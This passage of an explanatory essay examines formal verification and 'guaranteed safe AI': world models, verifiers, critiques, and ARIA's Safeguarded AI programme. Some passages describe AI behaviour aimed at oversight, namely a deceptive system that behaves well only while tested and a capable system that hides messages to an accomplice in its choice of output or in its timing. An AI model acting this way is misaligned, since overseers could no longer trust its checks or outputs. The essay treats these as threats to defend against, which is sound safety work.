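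Qwen-VL, a model that interprets images, gave safe driving advice at most 10% of the time in scenes with a right turn in the rain. Chaudhary and colleagues also combined their method with BEAVER and found that a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion weights had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email addresses when given adversarial prompts.

Chaudhary and colleagues consider the methods behind VNN-COMP "fundamentally incompatible" with modern language models. They argue that these methods do not scale, lose too much precision and need access to weights that companies keep secret. They also think some failures are inevitable among so many possible prompts, so they consider a statistical guarantee the strongest achievable in practice. BEAVER is a partial exception, since its limits for a single prompt are exact.

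A statistical guarantee is far weaker than a proof about every output. If the email agent answers 300 random test messages and every reply passes, the same formula gives, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 1.2%. At that limit, an agent that sends a million emails could still send 12,000 bad ones. To lower the limit to one in a million, the owner would need about 3.7 million passes in a row. The result also applies only to messages drawn from the same distribution as the test messages, and an attacker doesn't choose messages at random. Statistical guarantees are better suited to comparing versions or exposing a bad one than to certifying that a version will never fail.

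### What retraining does to a proof

A proof about a network applies to particular weights. Suppose retraining changes the last line of the hand-worked network from y = h₁ − h₂ to y = h₁ − 1.1h₂. The input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 now gives y = −0.1, so the predicate is false. The old proof is still valid, but it describes a network no longer in use. Wadhwa and colleagues likewise limit their guarantees to the weights they verified.

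Sometimes a proof can cover a range of weights. If w is the weight on h₂, then y = (1 − w)x₁ + (1 + w)x₂ whenever h₂ is active, so the predicate holds for every w from 0 to 1. Retraining could move w anywhere in that range without a new proof, but the original network had w = 1, so any increase would break the guarantee. The latest version of NNV, one of the tools in the competition, can do this kind of analysis for small changes to weights. SEVerA's guarantee covers all weights only because it comes from a checker and a fallback around the model.

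The alternative is to verify again after each update. The competition does this for a set of small networks that certify a controller's safety, treating the versions before and after fine-tuning as separate problems. For ACAS Xu, all 186 checks would finish within six hours on one machine, even if each ran to its time limit. A gate could therefore verify a retrained version overnight before admitting it.

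That gate would meet both the "for every version" and "for every input" clauses if the verifier is sound. A system that submits thousands of versions is likely to trigger even a rare bug in the verifier, and the gate could then admit an unsafe version with a false proof. The email agent's owner can't use such a gate yet, because no tool can prove a useful property of a large language model for every message a customer might write.

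## Can a proof about outputs become a guarantee about the world?

Even if someone proved that every email the agent could write quotes the account number in the company's records, a customer could still lose money because the records might be wrong. The owner cares about what happens to customers, but the proof only relates the agent's outputs to its inputs. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a developer needs a world model, which describes how the environment responds to what the system does, to verify claims about outcomes.

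### A cold store for vaccines

An AI system might control the cooling in a warehouse where vaccines must stay between 2 and 8°C. Every ten minutes, it outputs a number c from 0 to 1, which is how many degrees the cooling unit will remove before the next output. A checker can confirm that c is between 0 and 1, but a system that always outputs 0 passes this check while the vaccines spoil. A better rule would use the thermometer reading, such as "c is at least 0.5 whenever the temperature is above 5°C". Even this rule protects the vaccines only if removing 0.5°C every ten minutes is enough, which depends on the warehouse.

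An engineer supplies the missing fact as a model:

> T′ = T + w − c, with w anywhere from 0 to 0.4

T is the temperature now, T′ is the temperature ten minutes later, and w is the warming from outside. Suppose the system sets c to 0.5 whenever T is above 5, and to 0 otherwise. The proof has two cases:

- **T is between 2 and 5.** The cooling is off, so T′ is between 2 and 5.4.
- **T is above 5 and at most 8.** The cooling is on, so T′ is between 4.5 and 7.9.

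Either way, T′ is in the permitted range, so the next step starts there too. By induction, the temperature never leaves that range. This is a guarantee about the vaccines, but only if the model is accurate. If a driver leaves the loading door open and w rises to 0.9, the vaccines spoil even though the proof is still valid.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues use the term "guaranteed safe AI" for approaches that combine a world model, a specification and a verifier to produce a quantitative guarantee. In the cold store, the equation is the world model and the temperature range is the specification. The verifier establishes that, under that model, the system satisfies the specification. An opaque network can propose each value of c as long as a verifier approves it, so nobody needs to understand how the AI system works.

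They rank world models, like specifications, by how much safety each kind would provide if it succeeded. The lowest level has no model and relies on whatever the training data implied. The next levels are, in order, black-box simulators, models that AI generates and people test against scientific knowledge, models that experts have fully audited, and models with a proof that they correctly summarize the laws of physics. An engineer's audit would put the cold-store equation at the audited level, and a proof from the physics of the walls that w can't exceed 0.4 would raise it to the next. The top level needs no model because the specification holds in every possible world. The ban on card numbers in emails arguably belongs at this level, but a rule about vaccine temperatures can't.

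Their scale for verifiers runs from informal tests to proofs:

| Level | What the verifier provides | In the cold store |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee | The engineer trusts the system |
| 1–3 | Tests, from improvised to standardized to partly random | The system runs through 1,000 simulated days |
| 4–5 | An automated search for failures | A program looks for weather that spoils the vaccines |
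| 6–7 | A search that would cover every case if it ran forever | The program would eventually try all possible weather |
| 8 | A search with a known limit on what it has missed so far | The program also reports how much weather remains untried |
| 9 | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero | A computer-checked proof covers every w from 0 to 0.4 |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check | The two cases above |

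Dalrymple and colleagues want level 8 or higher for dangerous systems. Tests are informative only if the test conditions resemble real use, and a deceptive system might recognize a test and behave well until it ends. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

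Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote that paper, had made a stronger claim in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), that such systems are "the only path to controllable AGI". They want proofs that extend down to the hardware, so that every sensor, memory chip and processor provably meets its specification and reveals any tampering. Tegmark argues in his talk *Provably Safe AI* that AGI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as selling drugs without them is.

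### If the model is wrong one time in a thousand

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how far to trust a proof when the model may be wrong. Suppose the model is wrong at each step with probability at most ε. A system with a proof of safety relative to that model then stays safe for n real steps with probability at least:

> (1 − ε)ⁿ

The model is right at the first step with probability at least 1 − ε, and at all of the first n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The proof applies whenever the model is right at every step. For ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, which is about a week in the cold store, the guaranteed probability is about 37%. Raising it to 99% for the week would need an ε of about 1 in 100,000, which would still guarantee only 59% over a year.

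These figures are lower limits. Ten minutes with the door open does no damage if the store is at 4°C, so the real chance of keeping the vaccines safe may be much higher than 37%. But the multiplication assumes that ε is the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far. If ε is instead the overall chance of an error at each step, the guaranteed probability falls to 1 − nε, which is zero in this example.

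A capable AI system makes ε hard to estimate, because it searches for actions that look good, and some actions look good only because its model is wrong about them. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) imagines a delivery robot that has trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor and then finds a shortcut. The robot's model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts drive there, and the robot has never encountered them. An error rate measured in the corridor does not apply to the shortcut. Delgrange proposes that the verifier keep checking the model against reality and mark such routes as uncertified, but this is a research agenda and not yet a working system.

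### Must the model match the world exactly?

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while AI systems act in a physical world that we can describe only roughly. Dickson's example is NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs. Their proof did not cover the descent itself or the effects of a transistor failure. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

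Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be accurate without being exact. The cold-store equation limits how much the temperature can change without predicting the temperature itself, and the proof covers every sequence of weather within those limits. Ammann calls this a sound over-approximation, because the model allows everything that can happen and some things that can't. The modeller can also ignore details that don't matter. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the robot learned to beat most amateurs it played. The rough model was useful, but it provided no guarantee, because nobody certified how far the springs could differ from real rubber.

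Dickson also raises the problem of initial conditions, since predicting what a drug or virus will do to a person may require detailed measurements of that person's body. In 2024, Google researchers finished mapping a millionth of a human brain. The map took 1.4 petabytes, so at that rate a whole brain would need 1.4 million petabytes. Ammann answers that only an exact prediction needs complete data. The cold-store proof works from any starting temperature between 2 and 8°C, so a thermometer is enough to check the initial condition.

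Both replies answer the demand for exactness, but they leave open whether useful limits exist. The engineer could let w range up to 2 degrees to allow for an open door. The model would then be more likely to be true, but no controller could satisfy the specification, because the cooling unit removes at most 1 degree per step. One commenter on Ammann's post, who attended the workshop behind the framework paper, calls it "risible" to claim that sound limits can also be informative. This is too sweeping, since engineers already write adequate models by hand for some aircraft controllers, as Dalrymple and colleagues note. They can do so because people design aircraft to behave predictably. The criticism is much stronger for systems that nobody designed, such as human bodies and minds.

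### Has the problem only moved?

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a popular tool for testing programs on random inputs, objects that with a world model "you've just moved it around a bit". In the cold store, the owner has to trust the figure of 0.4 instead of the AI system. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

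Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that a world model is often simpler than a system that performs well in the environment the model describes. For example, the rules of chess are much shorter than a program that plays chess well.

Hatfield-Dodds is right that the problem moves from the AI system to the model of its environment, but this helps if the model is easier to check. It helps most when the system improves itself. Retraining a warehouse controller does not change the warehouse, so engineers can audit one model of it and use that model to verify every later version of the controller. The advantage disappears when the environment is as complex as the AI system. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a highly accurate model of human behaviour would itself be an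 AGI. Their alternative is to specify a set of possible behaviours for each person and require the system to be safe for all of them. This could work for pedestrians, whose running speed is limited, but nobody has proposed a comparable limit on how a reader might respond to an email.

### The dispute over DNA

Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal for provably safe DNA synthesizers has attracted the most criticism. Hatfield-Dodds takes it to require a proof that each sequence is safe for humans, and says this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson argues that the only way to predict a new virus's effects precisely would be to simulate it inside a whole body for years. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and in 2022 one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell.

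Ammann's answer is to check only whether a virus's proteins could let it into a human cell, which avoids simulating the illness. Omohundro, in a comment on Ammann's post, says that a biosafety board, not the synthesizer, was meant to decide which DNA is safe. The board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show that the synthesizer can't make anything else, even if a hostile AI controls the computer attached to it.

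Omohundro's version answers the objection by removing biology from the proof. The requirement becomes "this sequence is on the list", which is again a predicate on an output, and the board takes responsibility for the consequences. But researchers then can't make any sequence the board has not examined. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a more ambitious design, in which an AI system would verify that the risk from any given sequence stays below a set limit. Dickson's criticism still applies to this design because it needs a model of how molecular structure relates to disease.

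### Short guarantees and a backup controller

Dickson expects any guarantees about physical behaviour to cover only short periods. Ammann replies that a short period can be enough if there is a backup controller like the one suggested for power grids.

Suppose a new AI system runs the cold store and does most of its cooling at night, when electricity is cheap. The rule that switches cooling on above 5°C is the backup. A gate accepts the AI system's choice of c only if:

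> T − c ≥ 2 and T + 0.4 − c ≤ 8

These conditions ensure that the temperature will still be in range ten minutes later, whatever the weather. At 7.8°C, for example, the gate rejects any c below 0.2 and lets the backup choose. From any temperature in that range, the backup can keep the vaccines safe indefinitely, as the two-case proof showed. Checking one step ahead therefore protects the vaccines for as long as the model is right, and the AI system can retrain any number of times without a new proof.

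This answers Dickson's objection about time for any system with a reliable way back to safety, but it does not help if the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a monitor that compares predictions with observations and triggers the backup when they differ, but the monitor can act only after the first mismatch. If the AI system has let the store reach 7.8°C and sets c to 0.2, one step with 0.9 degrees of warming takes the temperature to 8.5°C before the monitor can respond. A stricter gate that kept the store below 7°C would leave enough room for that step.

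### Hidden messages and the wrong machine

A highly capable system might also hide something harmful in an output that passes every check. If eight plans satisfy the specification, the system can send an accomplice three bits of information by choosing among them. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the accepted solution is the only one. The system can then only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Few practical problems have a single acceptable solution, so Ammann also proposes the weaker option of limiting how much information the choice can convey. Another commenter notes that the system could also send a message through how long it takes to answer.

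Dickson asks how anyone could know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. A synthesizer might contain a backdoor or a manufacturing defect, and someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine running it. In reply, Ammann proposes using cryptography to tie each proof to a particular system, along with tamper-resistant hardware. But in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a plan for a British research programme, Ammann still lists it as an open challenge to give outsiders good reason to believe that a proof is about the system in question.

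### Which systems would be left out?

Hatfield-Dodds first argues in the talk that large models have far too many weights to verify. Ammann agrees but says guaranteed safe AI does not require verifying them. The proof concerns what a system proposes to do, judged against the world model, so the network that made the proposal can stay opaque.

The objection about scope is harder to answer. Ammann accepts that the approach does not suit chatbots but argues that the benefits of many narrow applications would add up. Verified software and infrastructure, for example, would give a hostile AI system fewer ways to cause a disaster. The commenter from the workshop complains that advocates cite closed domains to argue that the method is feasible, but advanced general AI to argue that it is important. Another commenter asks what share of economically valuable work could meet such standards of proof,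 which Ammann's post does not estimate.

Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that people would accept the restriction. Machine learning outperforms hand-written software at many tasks, so companies will keep using it. An AI system that only answers questions is not a stable alternative, because anyone can turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what to do next and carrying out the answer. Omohundro replies that people could give a powerful system a formal statement of any problem they want solved and get back a solution with a proof. But that assumes people can state their problems formally, which is often the hardest part.

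Dickson's simplest objection is that if these proofs were practical, they would be so valuable that some would already exist. Drones do not come with proofs that they can't crash, and Dickson knows of no such proof for any machine in physical use. Defenders point to HACMS, a programme at the US defence research agency DARPA. It put formally verified software, including an operating-system core called seL4, into real vehicles. The verified components withstood sustained attack by experts, even in a crewed helicopter. But HACMS, like the Perseverance engineers, proved properties of software. It did not prove that the helicopter would stay in the air. Omohundro has a better reply, which is that proofs have been rare because they take so much skilled labour, and AI will soon make them much easier to produce.

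### Proving has become easier than modelling

That prediction about proofs has largely come true. By the time Ammann replied to the critics, the best success rate on miniF2F, a benchmark of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. This progress does not refute Dickson, who expected AI to help with proofs and argued that modelling and specification were the greatest difficulties.

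Dickson predicted that AI would not help much with those models until it was superintelligent, which would be too late. Dickson argued that experts had already spent millions of hours on such models, so adding expert-level AI systems would not transform the work. This is unconvincing, because a thousand times as much expert labour would transform most fields. Ammann describes a more modest role for an AI assistant, which would draft parts of a model and suggest cases that its human authors have missed. For example, it might ask the cold-store engineer what happens when someone leaves the door open. Ammann wants people to audit the result, since an AI system that wrote the whole model could introduce errors, by accident or on purpose.

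There is much less evidence of progress on these parts of the problem. The best model that Agarwal and colleagues tested got more than a fifth of its contracts wrong, and those were for short programs with no physical environment. Delgrange reports that current methods for verifying a system as it learns either need an accurate model in advance, need complete knowledge of the environment's dynamics, or don't scale. More reasoning can't always replace measurement. An AI system could find the cold-store proof in seconds, but somebody has to observe the warehouse to learn how often drivers leave the door open.

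### ARIA changes course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding a large attempt to put these ideas into practice. The *Safeguarded AI* programme has a budget of £59 million, according to its home page. Dalrymple was its first director. The original 2024 plan was to show that AI could be economically valuable under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers.

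In late 2025, the programme dropped its plan to develop specialized AI for this work. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had exceeded expectations, so general models would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for that research went to tools for modelling and proof instead. ARIA then cancelled a planned call for projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity its main application. It said that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available".

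Ammann, who has since become director, writes in the programme's 2026 plan that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. That supports Hatfield-Dodds's doubts about whether people would accept the restriction. The programme now aims mainly to make society more resilient, starting with software and hardware that attackers can't easily break. A call that closed in July 2026 sought teams to build verified components and other teams to attack them.

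Security software is a sensible place to start, because much of a program's environment is other software with exact rules. The change fits Dickson's prediction that useful results would look like existing code verification. But the change is weak evidence that modelling the physical world has failed, since ARIA gave other reasons and cancelled the call before any of those projects began. ARIA's earlier projects on physical systems are continuing. One team interviewed more than 80 pharmaceutical supply chain workers and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

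Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will have to place most of their trust in the specifications and assumptions. The programme, which ends in 2027, is therefore also developing ways for a small team to audit these while AI agents do the rest.

The wider field has reached a similar position. After an international meeting in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries set out priorities for AI safety research. They judged that quantitative verification is not yet common or practical for the most advanced AI systems and can't yet support strong assurances about their behavior. They still recommended more work on it, including proofs about the code that AI writes, the software around a model and the measures that contain the model.
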